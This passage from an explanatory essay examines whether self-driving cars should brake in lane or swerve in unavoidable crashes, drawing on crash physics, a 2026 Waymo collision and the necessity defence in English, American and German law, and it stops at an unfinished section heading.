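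The third step is convincing because a car's motion is much easier to predict when it brakes hard in a straight line than when it swerves sharply onto grass. The fourth step is plausible, but Hölzer describes the difficulties without measuring how large the errors are.

Hölzer's argument is weakest where it claims that braking reduces risk best because it "minimises uncertainty". An option with a less certain outcome can still be the better one. Suppose the software estimates 0.36 deaths if the car brakes and between 0 and 0.2 if it steers. The estimate for steering is much less precise, but even its highest value is below 0.36. A better version of the rule would let the car steer when the highest credible estimate of deaths from steering is lower than the estimate for braking. Hölzer could accept this, since he objects only to swerves whose results the car cannot predict well enough.

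He also argues that braking fits the rules Paulo and Kirchmair propose, which include reducing risk, obeying traffic law and interfering as little as possible. But their rules also include saving the greatest number, and a car that always brakes in lane will sometimes fail to do that.

Thomson's change of mind supports Hölzer's view less than he suggests. He thinks that giving up her original judgement would in practice mean no longer treating redirection as an option. But Thomson came to reject turning the trolley only for the bystander. She still thought the driver may turn it, and a self-driving car is more like the driver than the bystander.

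### How speed changes the comparison

The cost of a braking default depends heavily on speed. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to move sideways by its own width grows only in proportion to speed. With the standard case's figures (braking at 8 m/s², sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² and a 2 m shift), the distances after the reaction time are:

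stopping distance = v² / 16

steering distance = v × √(2 × 2 / 6) ≈ 0.82v

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 11 m |
| 70 km/h | 24 m | 16 m |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 29 m |

The distance a car needs to stop equals the distance it needs to steer round a full-width obstacle at about 47 km/h. Below that speed, a car with room to steer round the obstacle also has room to stop. A braking default therefore has little disadvantage on slow city streets, except where a smaller sideways movement would be enough to avoid the obstacle.

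At 130 km/h on a motorway, a car that sees an obstacle 50 m ahead has room to steer round it but will hit it hard if it only brakes. Swerving at that speed is also far more likely to end in a spin or a second crash than at lower speeds, so a good estimate of the risks of braking and swerving matters most on motorways.

### Bends and choices within the lane

A car braking on a bend must keep steering to stay on the road, so some people are wrong to defend braking there as simply letting the car carry on. At 70 km/h on a bend with a radius of 100 m, staying in lane takes a sideways acceleration of 3.8 m/s². Tyres share their grip between turning and braking, so with 8 m/s² available in total, only about 7 m/s² is left for braking at first. In the middle of a junction, there may be no lane markings to follow.

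A car braking on a bend has to steer to stay in its lane, so braking in lane is an active manoeuvre. This doesn't show that the rule is wrong, but the default has to mean "brake along the path the car was already due to take", not "do nothing". Somebody has to define that path. This is workable because other people can usually see where a lane leads or which way a car is turning.

Even with a braking default, the planner needs a further rule for choosing between people in the same lane, which is a harder problem. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane can move 0.8 m to either side without crossing a marking. If one person is standing near the left edge and another near the right, that movement may determine which of them the car hits. Regulation 157 would allow either choice. An engineer could forbid all sideways movement, but the car would then hit people it could have missed by half a metre.

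### Swerves that are probably safe

Critics of the default point out that braking may kill several people when a swerve would have killed nobody. Hölzer's default allows exceptions, so it does not conflict with swerving when the software has determined that the swerve is harmless. Regulation 157 even requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another.

The main disagreement is about swerves that are probably, but not certainly, safe. Suppose the pavement in the standard case looks empty, but a parked van could be hiding someone. Using Rosén and Sander's death rates, braking causes 0.11 expected deaths, and a hidden pedestrian hit at 70 km/h would have a 35% chance of dying. Leaving aside the risk to the occupant, steering causes fewer expected deaths if the chance that someone is there is below 31%.

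A rule that required 99% certainty would keep the car in its lane whenever that chance was between 1% and 31%. This would protect people who might be on the pavement, but at a 10% chance, for example, braking would cause about three times as many expected deaths as steering.

Accepting some extra risk to the people in view is reasonable, since a hidden pedestrian would be uninvolved and the software's estimate of 10% might be wrong. But requiring near-certainty that the way is clear seems too strict when three people are in plain view. Regulators could set and publish the required certainty instead of leaving each manufacturer to interpret "safe". Regulation 157 offers little guidance because its suggested benchmark models of an attentive driver cover braking but not swerving.

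### The default as a choice of victims

A manufacturer that makes braking in lane the default knows roughly whom it will harm, namely people in the road, such as pedestrians who are crossing, cyclists, and drivers standing beside broken-down cars. People on the pavement will be safer. The manufacturer has decided in advance where the car will go, although Paulo and Kirchmair describe not steering as a conscious decision to let "fate" take its course. This does not settle whether the law treats the default as an act or an omission.

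The default still differs from a rule that compares the people on each side, because it ignores who they are and how many there are. People on the pavement can also rely on it. Both are good reasons to prefer the default when the risks are similar, but they weaken as the difference in harm grows.

### Choosing at random

Another way to avoid picking victims in advance is to let chance decide, which the American philosopher Patrick Lin considered in a 2014 essay. A random choice would not discriminate, and it would resemble a human driver's unpredictable reaction in an emergency. But Lin pointed out that people build self-driving cars partly because they should make better decisions than humans do.

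In the standard case, as in the brake-failure case, a coin toss would double the expected deaths.

A random draw is also technically difficult because a planner chooses from many trajectories, not just two. If 80 of them hit the person on the left and 20 hit the person on the right, a random draw gives the person on the left an 80% chance of being hit, only because of how the software generated the paths. The planner would have to group the trajectories by victim before drawing.

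The car would also have to make its random draw only once. A planner that replans ten times a second would make about eight draws in the 0.8 seconds before impact. If each were an independent coin toss, the car would keep to one side in fewer than 1% of cases and change sides at least once in the rest. Storing the first result and reusing it prevents this, and recording it would let investigators reconstruct the decision.

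Choosing at random is most useful as a tie-breaker between two people in the same lane who face equal risks. It gives each of them the same chance of escaping, whereas a fixed rule such as "keep left" harms the person on the same side every time.

### What companies have described

In 2016 Car and Driver reported that Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, had said the company's cars would protect their occupants first. The company replied that the magazine had misquoted him, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives. That position excludes rules that weigh lives, but it does not settle when a car should steer away rather than brake in its lane.

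On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had entered the road from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California. Waymo writes in *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) that the car detected the child at once and "braked hard", slowing from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it made contact.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that the car was empty and had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school. It struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone. The road was dry and the child had minor injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

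Steering would probably not have helped. With the braking and steering figures from the standard case, a car at 17 mph needs 3.6 m to stop but 6.2 m to move 2 m sideways. Braking also removed most of the danger, since at 6 mph the car had about an eighth of the kinetic energy it had at 17 mph.

Using its own peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, a figure that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) also quotes. The estimate assumes the human was "in this same situation", so it compares reactions and does not show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph in the first place.

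The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution. NHTSA (2026) notes that the collision happened during drop-off hours within two blocks of the school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The figures for the car's speed before and at impact come from Waymo.

Those speeds suggest that the car would have stopped in time if it had been going about 1 mph slower. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, so a car with the same distance to brake would have stopped from √253, or about 16 mph. The child might still have run into the stationary car.

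GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal in the UN working group on automated driving that not every collision should count as a failure to meet the rules. The reason given is that some collisions are unavoidable, for example when a road user suddenly appears. The Santa Monica collision was unavoidable in the last second, but the car had already passed a school, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked vehicles, and driving only 1 mph slower might have prevented the impact.

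## The necessity defence in English and American law

A car can follow every technical rule and still kill somebody because its software steered it towards them. In England or the United States, prosecutors could then consider a homicide charge against the manufacturer or the people who approved the software. One possible defence is necessity, which covers someone who broke the criminal law to prevent an equal or greater harm.

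A manufacturer whose cars brake without leaving their lane would rarely need the necessity defence, because a careful driver who cannot stop in time usually commits no crime. The defence matters mainly for cars programmed to steer into a person or thing that would otherwise have been safe.

### Justification and excuse

Lawyers divide defences into justifications and excuses. A justification makes the act lawful, so someone who kills an attacker in reasonable self-defence has done nothing wrong in law. An excuse leaves the act unlawful but frees the actor from blame, as when a bank clerk hands over the bank's money at gunpoint.

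The difference also affects third parties. Anyone may help with a justified act, and nobody may lawfully resist it. In 1999 the American legal scholar George Christie drew the uncomfortable conclusion that if diverting a trolley towards one man is justified, his family may not stop the person at the switch, and strangers may hold the family back by force.

Necessity can be an excuse or a justification. It excuses people whose will gives way under extreme pressure, a defence English lawyers usually call duress of circumstances. It justifies the conduct of people who choose the lesser of two evils, even if they choose calmly.

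Only the justification could cover a program written in advance, because programmers are in no danger themselves and have months to discuss the choice, so they can't claim that fear overwhelmed them. In the leading English judgment, *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that a calm decision can qualify. It quoted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, as recognising that such a decision "may be the result of careful judgment". German lawyers have examined more closely whether the danger may still be months away.

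English courts seldom have to decide whether necessity is a justification or an excuse, since a successful defendant is not guilty either way. But a company needs to know before it sells a car whether the program is lawful, and the possibility that a jury will excuse it afterwards is little help.

### Property sacrificed for lives

In Mouse's Case (1608), a storm threatened to sink a barge, and a passenger threw overboard a casket containing £113. The casket's owner, a fellow passenger called Mouse, sued and lost. According to Edward Coke's report, the judges held that passengers may throw goods overboard to save lives. Owners of the lost goods could claim against the ferryman if he had overloaded the barge, but had to bear their own losses if the storm alone caused the danger.

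A Texas case from 1974 comes closer to the standard case. Armando Ruiz was driving in El Paso when a truck swerved into his lane. He braked and turned right, lost control on the gravel shoulder, and hit a sign and other property on Roy Forman's premises. The jury found that Ruiz had not been negligent, but he still had to pay $270. Ward (1974) explained for the state's Court of Civil Appeals in *Ruiz v. Forman* that people may enter another person's land to escape serious harm but are liable for the damage they do there. Ruiz was liable because he had turned off the road on purpose.

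Mouse bore his own loss and Forman did not, which makes sense because throwing the casket overboard saved Mouse too, while Forman gained nothing from Ruiz's escape. The owner of the parked car in the variant is in Forman's position, so steering into the car could be lawful and still require someone to compensate the owner. Coke's remark about the overloaded barge suggests that if the self-driving car was going too fast for the street, whoever was responsible for its speed should pay.

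Both cases were civil claims, so neither determines what counts as a crime. But a prosecutor seems to have little reason to charge someone who wrecked a car to save three lives and then paid for the damage.

### Two lifeboats

In 1841 the American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg and sank. Its crew and about half of its passengers escaped in two boats, the larger of which was leaking and badly overloaded. When the sea became rough, the crew of this boat threw sixteen passengers overboard but no crew members. A passing ship rescued the rest.

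Prosecutors charged one crewman, Alexander Holmes, with manslaughter. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, Baldwin told the jury that if two people cannot both survive, neither commits a crime by struggling for the only means of safety. The rule did not apply to someone with a duty to put the other person first, as sailors had toward their passengers. The jury convicted Holmes but asked for mercy, and Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine.

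Baldwin also suggested that the crew might have had a defence if they had drawn lots, although it is unclear whether this was ever the law. One victim, Francis Askin, had asked them to wait until morning and then draw lots. Lyons (2013) recounts in *Slaughter of the Innocents* that Askin struggled violently as Holmes put him over the side, yet the boat did not sink. After daybreak, when the danger had passed, the crew found two more men in hiding and threw them out as well, only hours before the rescue. The crew badly misjudged what was necessary, even though they were there and their own lives were at stake.

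The best-known English case also began in a lifeboat. In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank, leaving three men and the ship's boy in an open boat with two tins of turnips. After nearly three weeks, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the boy, who was ill. The third man refused to take part in the killing, but all three survived by eating the body. A ship picked them up four days later, and they freely admitted what they had done (Brooke, 2015, *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*).

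The court held that Dudley and Stephens had committed murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked who was to judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives: "Is it to be strength, or intellect, or what?" He objected that the person who benefited from the killing would also decide whether it was necessary. He added that allowing the sailors a defence would divorce the law from morality. They served six months.

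Only some of these objections apply to cars. A manufacturer is not trying to save its own life, though it does profit if its program favours its own customers. A program that counts each person once does not compare anybody's strength or intellect. The question of who should judge is just as hard for cars, and perhaps harder, because one company's answer would apply to every car it sells.

Some English writers have imagined cases closer to driving. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and historian of criminal law, described a ship that can avoid hitting another ship only by running down a small boat. Glanville Williams, a leading twentieth-century criminal lawyer, described a pilot whose engine fails and who can come down either in a crowded stadium or in a street with a few pedestrians. Williams thought it praiseworthy to choose the street, because the pilot is only minimising a slaughter that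 will happen anyway.

The pilot's choice in Williams's example resembles the brake-failure case, except that the aircraft threatens both the street and the stadium. The example therefore fits better when all four people are standing in the road. It also comes from a textbook, and no court has ruled on it.

### The conjoined twins

In 2000 doctors in Manchester asked for permission to separate conjoined baby girls, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she depended on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Separation would kill Mary within minutes. Without it, Jodie's heart would fail and both girls would die, probably within three to six months. Their parents, devout Catholics, refused consent.

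The surgeons needed a defence to murder even though nobody wished Mary dead. In English law, a person who knows that death or serious injury is virtually certain to follow from an act intends that result. (A programmer may know only that serious injury is likely, so manslaughter might be the more natural charge.)

All three judges allowed the operation, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Ward compared it to defending Jodie against a fatal threat, although Mary was entirely innocent. Lord Justice Robert Walker held that Mary's death was not the purpose of the surgery. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity and took three requirements from Stephen:

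1. The act is needed to avoid inevitable and irreparable evil.
2. It goes no further than is reasonably necessary.
3. The evil it inflicts is not out of proportion to the evil it avoids.

Brooke had to explain why Dudley and Stephens's conviction did not decide this case. He reasoned that nobody was choosing a victim, because Mary's own condition already meant she would die early. He compared her with a man who froze on a rope ladder when a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The man blocked the only escape route for dozens of people in the water until, after at least ten minutes, an army corporal had him pushed off. Brooke also compared her with the passengers of a pilotless aircraft, out of control and heading for a town, who would die whether or not somebody brought it down early.

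Brooke also held that necessity does not require an emergency in the ordinary sense. This point helps programmers more than any other in the case, because it means that deliberation does not rule out the defence. *Necessity as a Justification in Re A (Children)* argues that his decision is best read as recognising a justification and not merely an excuse. This seems right, since the surgeons were considering a planned operation and nobody was threatening them.

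But Ward confined the ruling to cases that meet three conditions: one person can live only if the other dies, the other's continued existence will soon kill them both, and the other could never survive independently. A healthy pedestrian on a pavement meets neither of the last two. In *separating conjoined twins*, a legal note for a British hospital, Wheeler (2019) doubts that even surgeons could still rely on the decision.

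The Court of Appeal discussed a stricter Canadian decision, *Perka v The Queen* (1984), about a ship that bad weather and breakdowns had driven into port with over 33 tons of cannabis on board. Most of the Canadian judges treated necessity only as an excuse. Justice Bertha Wilson would have allowed it as a justification for someone who breaks one legal duty to fulfil another, but could not see how it could ever justify a killing.

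### The American choice of evils

American legislatures had a much broader rule available. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal codes. Section 3.02 words necessity as a choice of evils. In the version that the encyclopedia article *Justification* gives, it covers conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid an evil to themselves or somebody else, on three conditions:

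1. The evil avoided is greater than the one that the offence exists to prevent.
2. No other legal provision deals with the specific situation.
3. The legislature has not plainly shown that it meant to exclude the defence.

Under a further subsection, anyone who recklessly or negligently created the dilemma loses the defence against charges that require only recklessness or negligence. For example, a manufacturer that carelessly let its cars do 70 km/h on a street that called for 50 could not use section 3.02 against a charge of negligent homicide.

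The section does not mention killing, but Lyons quotes the official commentary's claim that taking a life, when it produces a net saving of lives, "may promote the very value" that homicide law protects. On the assumed death rates, the commentary would support braking in the standard case but steering if the brakes fail. The three conditions give no extra protection to the person on the pavement.

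A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on this commentary, which has persuaded more academics than judges. Lyons finds that courts still refuse a necessity defence for killing innocent people, and *Homicide by Necessity* (2013) describes the refusal as almost universal in modern law.

Treating section 3.02 as American law is also misleading. The foreword to the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) counts 34 state codes that the project influenced, but the influence varied greatly. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any general necessity defence, and he calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". The textbook section *§ 22.02 General Rules* cites a count of 44 American jurisdictions that recognise necessity in some form, which is compatible with Hoffheimer's finding because courts can recognise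 a defence that no statute contains.

Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute copies most of the Code's wording but requires the harm to be "imminent". This small change could defeat a defence based on a decision made a year before the crash.

### Santoni de Sio's principles for cars

In 2017 the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed using this body of law as a guide to programming cars. He reasoned that philosophers and the public disagree about whom a car should hit, while lawyers have had to reach answers in real emergencies. He asked why lawyers so rarely accept what he calls the simple utilitarian reading of necessity, which holds that fewer deaths are always the lesser evil and that a person may therefore kill one to save several.

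Part of his explanation is that lives may not be comparable, which he interprets in three ways. On the conceptual reading, there is no common scale for lives, just as there is none for comparing a van Gogh with a Bible that a religious family has handed down for generations. On the epistemic reading, a scale may exist, but people in an emergency lack the time or information to use it. On the moral reading, each person has a right to life that others must respect regardless of the totals.

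Faster computers could help only with part of the epistemic problem. Santoni de Sio points out that a policy of sacrificing some people for others has long-term effects, such as making everyone feel less safe, that are very hard to include in a calculation.

The conceptual and epistemic readings are weaker objections to counting than he suggests. A planner can add up expected deaths without a value for any particular life, because it gives each person the same weight. If nobody could rank three deaths against one, neither choice would be better, so incomparability wouldn't favour staying in lane. Only the moral reading could rule out killing the smaller group, and it raises again the dispute over whether numbers should count.

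Santoni de Sio then considers the relationships between the people in an emergency, starting with their obligations to one another. Holmes's conviction suggests that a bus operator is not allowed to program its vehicles to protect its staff at the passengers' expense. But the sailors could choose only between themselves and their passengers, while a car can also hit bystanders who have no contract with anyone. A manufacturer's duty to its customers cannot cancel its duty not to injure bystanders.

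Agreements made in advance don't solve this. Thomson imagined a crew of track workers who take random positions each day and agree beforehand that fewer of them may die to save more in an emergency. Christie replied that nobody makes such agreements, and even if they did, a victim's consent is no defence to killing. Santoni de Sio thinks the law might accept a contract in which a car's user agrees to be the one sacrificed, but doubts that anyone would sign it.

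The next consideration is who is responsible for the danger. In *Goddard and Walker v Greenwood* (2003), the court put 80% of the blame on a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights, but the driver remained liable for part of the damages, as in *Jackson v Murray*. In a criminal trial, the victim's carelessness is usually no defence unless it was the sole cause of the death. Santoni de Sio concludes that a car may not target jaywalkers or cyclists without helmets. It may hit another vehicle rather than a pedestrian or cyclist, because people who use motor vehicles have brought the danger onto the road. But it may not choose to hit the safer of two vehicles, because their occupants have taken the same risk and such a rule would discourage people from buying safe cars.

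His argument from rights builds on Christie's point about the man's family at the switch. He argues that a person's right not to be killed outweighs other people's claim to be rescued, so the car may not endanger someone who was safe.

Finally, he stresses that the surgeons in the twins' case had a court's permission. An official decision guards against abuse, stops people from extending an exception to less clear cases, allows a better check on what will happen, and settles a matter on which citizens disagree.

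Three of his conclusions matter most for the standard case:

- A car may damage property, including itself, to avoid hurting people, and the law might even require it to.
- A car may not follow a program that systematically hits people who would otherwise be uninvolved.
- A public authority, preferably an elected one, should decide when a car may deliberately hit a person or another vehicle.

Santoni de Sio accepts that killing might be justified in rare cases. Suppose six vehicles are about to fall from a bridge, and a self-driving car can save five of them by pushing the sixth over the edge. The only person in the sixth is a toddler, who would die anyway and whose vehicle is endangering the others. This is close to the twins' case, but he admits that it is far-fetched and that no car could work it out.

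The argument from authority is weaker than the argument about property. Ward's list of limits does not include court permission, although Brooke mentioned that doctors would almost always have time to seek it. The judges also authorised one operation after hearing medical evidence about two particular children, whereas a regulator would approve a whole class of killings before anyone knew the victims or the facts. Approval by a regulator may still be better than leaving the choice to each manufacturer, but the twins' case gives it only limited support.

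### Keeling's restricted Pareto principle

Geoff Keeling, also a philosopher, objected in 2018 that Santoni de Sio's answer will not persuade people who reject its moral premises. A utilitarian does not accept that lives are incomparable, or that a right to life can forbid saving the greater number. The law has not settled which moral theory is right, and it can't bring about agreement between people who hold different theories by relying on premises that only some of them accept.

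This is a fair criticism of Santoni de Sio's hope of getting past moral disagreement. It is a weaker objection to his conclusions as legal advice, because a utilitarian engineer still has to obey the law of homicide.

Keeling's own proposal aims for agreement on a smaller set of cases. It uses an idea from economics. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would leave everyone at least as well off and somebody better off. His restricted Pareto principle then has three conditions:

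1. At least one person will suffer harm whatever happens.
2. Somebody must choose how to distribute harm between different people.
3. Exactly one of the possible distributions is Pareto efficient.

When all three hold, bringing about that distribution is justified, other things being equal. The principle gives only a sufficient condition, so if one of the three fails, the act is not necessarily wrong.

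The third condition is demanding. Write h(i, a) for the harm to person i under manoeuvre a. With a limited number of manoeuvres, every inefficient distribution is worse, in the Pareto sense, than some efficient one. If there is only one efficient distribution, it must therefore beat all the others. So the principle selects a manoeuvre a* only if

h(i, a*) ≤ h(i, a) for every person i and every alternative a

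In other words, nobody involved would do better under any other manoeuvre.

Keeling illustrates this with a head-on collision. A driverless car with one passenger is travelling at a safe speed on a narrow country road. As it rounds a blind bend, it meets a human-driven car coming the other way at high speed. The driverless car can brake, in which case its passenger and the other driver will most likely die, or swerve off the road, which will most likely kill only its passenger.

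| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Speeding driver |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Dies | Dies |
| Swerve off the road | Dies | Survives |

Swerving is the only efficient outcome, because it leaves the passenger no worse off than braking would and the driver much better off. The principle therefore justifies programming the car to swerve.

Keeling argues that three rival theories can accept swerving when the passenger would die whatever the car does. For utilitarians, swerving saves a life and causes no additional death. Contractualists such as Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, comparing one person's complaint with another's, and here no other manoeuvre would have left the passenger better off. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, often object to killing someone who would otherwise have lived, but that objection does not apply to this passenger.

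It still seems unjust that the innocent passenger dies while the driver who caused the crash survives. Braking would not correct the injustice, because it would kill the driver too without helping the passenger, and hardly anyone thinks speeding deserves death.

The passenger's better objection is that the table treats the outcomes as more certain than they are. Suppose she has a 90% chance of dying if the car brakes and a 92% chance if it swerves. Swerving is now slightly worse for her, so both outcomes are efficient and the principle no longer gives an answer. With 92% for braking and 90% for swerving, it would again require the car to swerve. No planner can estimate such risks to within two percentage points. Her own car would be giving up her last chance of survival for the sake of a stranger, based on an estimate that may be wrong. Keeling suspects that the principle can be adapted to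 incomplete information, but he does not work out how.

The principle also fits the law less closely than he claims. He derives it from the contrast between the two leading English cases. In his view, separating the twins was the only efficient outcome, whereas the sailors had several efficient outcomes, because each possible victim would have preferred someone else to die.

But Mary would have lived for some months without the operation. Partly for that reason, two of the three judges, Ward and Brooke, held that it was not in her best interests. If those months count, surgery left her worse off, and the twins' case had no unique efficient outcome. Keeling's account works only if dying within minutes and dying within months count as the same harm, or if Walker was right that separation benefited Mary too.

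The lifeboat case raises the opposite problem. If the ship's boy was so ill that he would have died whatever the others did, killing him left him no worse off by the same measure, and it was the only efficient choice. The principle would then justify the act that Lord Coleridge called murder. Keeling can avoid this by assuming that the boy might have recovered if he had been fed, but the court's reasoning did not depend on that assumption.

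Some people also reject the principle on moral grounds. The Archbishop of Westminster told the Court of Appeal that nobody may deliberately kill one innocent person to save another, even though both twins would otherwise die. People who agree with him would object to ramming the toddler's vehicle off the bridge. They might accept the swerve, since the purpose of leaving the road is not to kill the passenger.

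The principle's main limitation is that it rarely applies. The theories agree on it because it covers only cases in which nobody has to lose for somebody else to gain. In most cases of unavoidable harm, one manoeuvre is better for some people and another is better for others, and the theories disagree about these cases. A manufacturer could safely adopt the principle, but it would need another rule for most cases.

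### Both accounts in the standard case

| Case | Santoni de Sio's principles | Keeling's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Three pedestrians ahead, one on the pavement | Brake in lane | No answer |
| The same, with failed brakes | Stay in lane | No answer |
| Empty parked car in place of the person on the pavement | Probably steer into it | No answer |

In the first case, the person on the pavement does best if the car brakes, while the three pedestrians do best if it steers. Both outcomes are efficient, so Keeling's third condition fails. The same is true when the brakes have failed, and would be even with thirty people in the lane. Santoni de Sio's ban on involving safe people rules out steering each time, but many would find that hard to accept at thirty to one. He mentions a view that the usual limits no longer apply in a catastrophe, but its example involves a thousand lives, and he doubts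 that cars would often face anything similar.

Keeling's silence about the parked car is more surprising, because this is supposed to be the easy case. Steering into the parked car spares the three pedestrians but exposes the self-driving car's occupant to a 1% risk of death. The occupant would be better off if the car braked, so there is again no unique efficient outcome. If the self-driving car were also empty, steering would hurt nobody. The first condition would then fail, because harm to a person would be avoidable, and choosing the parked car would require no special principle.

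Santoni de Sio's rule about property favours steering, but it was not written for a crash that also endangers the occupant. He thinks a manufacturer has a duty to keep its customers safe but may not do so by sending the car into pedestrians. Exposing a passenger in a seat belt to a 1% risk probably doesn't breach that duty when the alternative is to hit three people. He gives no figure for the risk that would breach it, so a programmer following his principles would still have to decide how much danger the occupant may face.

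## Necessity in German law and the choice programmed in advance

German law distinguishes necessity that can make an act lawful, under section 34 of the Criminal Code, from necessity that can only remove the actor's blame, under section 35. English courts rarely need to tell the two apart. A German criminal court asks whether the conduct fits the definition of an offence, then whether it was unlawful, and finally whether the actor was to blame.

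### Sections 34 and 35

| | Section 34 (justifying) | Section 35 (excusing) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The act is lawful | The act is unlawful, but the actor is not guilty |
| What is in danger | Life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest | Life, limb or liberty |
| Who is in danger | Anyone | The actor, a relative or another close person |
| Weighing | The interest saved must substantially outweigh the one harmed | None |
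| Further limit | The act must be an adequate means of averting the danger | No excuse if the actor could be expected to accept the danger, for example because they caused it |

Both sections require a present danger that the actor cannot avert in any other way. Universität Trier's *Übersicht entschuldigender Notstand, § 35 StGB* explains that section 35 is limited to a closed list of interests and people because it involves no weighing. A shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank to save himself acts unlawfully but may go unpunished.

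The word "substantially" alone makes section 34 different from a rule that minimises total harm. If a driver could spare one stranger a broken leg by swerving and breaking another stranger's arm, the total harm might fall a little, but section 34 would not justify the swerve.

The parked car in the variant is the easy case in Germany too. Section 904 of the Civil Code requires owners to accept damage to their property when it averts a much greater harm, but lets them claim compensation. The car's owner would therefore be in the same position as Forman in Texas.

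### The switchman's verdict

Welzel's switchman acts unlawfully when he diverts the freight train into the track workers, however many passengers he saves. Section 34 would justify him only if the interest he saved clearly outweighed the one he harmed, as it would if there were only sheep on the siding. Section 35 could excuse him if his daughter were on the passenger train, but not if all the passengers were strangers.

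Many German scholars would still excuse him under an unwritten rule, the supra-statutory excuse, for people who sacrifice a few strangers to save many. It goes back to trials of psychiatrists who had handed over patients to the Nazi killing programme. The doctors claimed they had given up a few patients to prevent the murder of all the others. Many of these claims were lies, but where courts could not rule out a real conflict, they occasionally spared the doctors punishment up to 1949. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, has not done so since, and the conditions for the excuse remain unclear.

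Frank Peter Schuster, a criminal lawyer at the University of Würzburg, traced the verdict on the switchman to three principles in 2023:

1. Every human life has the same rank, and lives cannot be added up.
2. The duty not to kill outranks the duty to rescue.
3. A person who is already safe has a stronger claim than one who merely hopes for rescue.

Without such principles, Schuster argues, the state could force a healthy person to give up their organs to save five patients. That is a good reason not to count lives without limit, but it doesn't show that redirecting a danger is always just as wrong. Foot and Thomson both condemned killing a healthy person for their organs, yet in 1985 Thomson still thought a bystander was permitted to turn the trolley.

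As in Christie's example, the verdict affects what the people in danger may do. Because German law would at most excuse the switchman, the track workers may use force to stop him.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have borrowed heavily from German criminal law, but their necessity provisions are worded differently. Where the two interests are equal, these codes provide only that the actor is not criminally liable. They do not settle whether the act is unlawful, and scholars there disagree about whether the provision is a justification, an excuse or both. The switchman might therefore be more likely to avoid criminal liability in Japan than in Germany.

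### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man in a small aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demands were met. Partly in response, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act in 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the air force, as a last resort, to shoot down an aircraft that somebody was about to use to kill people.

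Six frequent flyers challenged the provision, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void. The court relied on the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Passengers on a hijacked plane can neither escape nor influence what happens. The court reasoned that if the state kills them to save people on the ground, it treats them as mere objects of an operation to rescue others.

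The court rejected all the replies from the government's side. One was that people who board a plane accept the risk of being shot down, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers would die anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last, and that nobody on the ground could reliably know that the passengers would die. Pilots had told the court that information from a hijacked plane is vague even in good weather.

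The German constitution forbids the state to authorise shooting down a plane to save the people below, even if the passengers will die whatever happens. Keeling's restricted Pareto principle would justify shooting in that case, because it leaves nobody worse off and some people much better off, at least if a few minutes of life do not count.

The judges treated the hijackers differently. They held that human dignity does not prevent the state from shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because the attackers created the danger and could end it at any moment by turning away. The provision was void even for this case, since parliament lacked the power to pass it. The court's reasoning about dignity gives little support to a program that targets jaywalkers, because a pedestrian who steps out carelessly is not attacking anybody and cannot stop the crash.

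The Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open how criminal law should treat a pilot who shot the plane down anyway. Most criminal lawyers nevertheless read the judgment as settling that section 34 does not permit weighing lives. The supra-statutory excuse might still protect the pilot from conviction, but it could not make the order lawful.

The lawyer Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, argues that a program can choose between lives without violating human dignity, because the law already distributes risks of death in advance. It permits vaccinations that very rarely kill, sets criteria for allocating donor organs, and in the United States used a lottery to draft soldiers for Vietnam. In her view, such arrangements respect dignity as long as they share the risks fairly.

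Her examples resemble the case of a swerving car to different degrees. A vaccine usually protects the person it endangers. A patient who waits in vain for a liver dies of a disease, and nobody has taken anything from them. The military draft is closer, because it exposed some people to death for purposes other than their own safety, but few would choose it as a model for road traffic. The examples show that planning for deaths is not in itself degrading, but whether a car may steer towards a person who was safe needs a separate argument.

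### Coca-Vila's test of who must bear a danger

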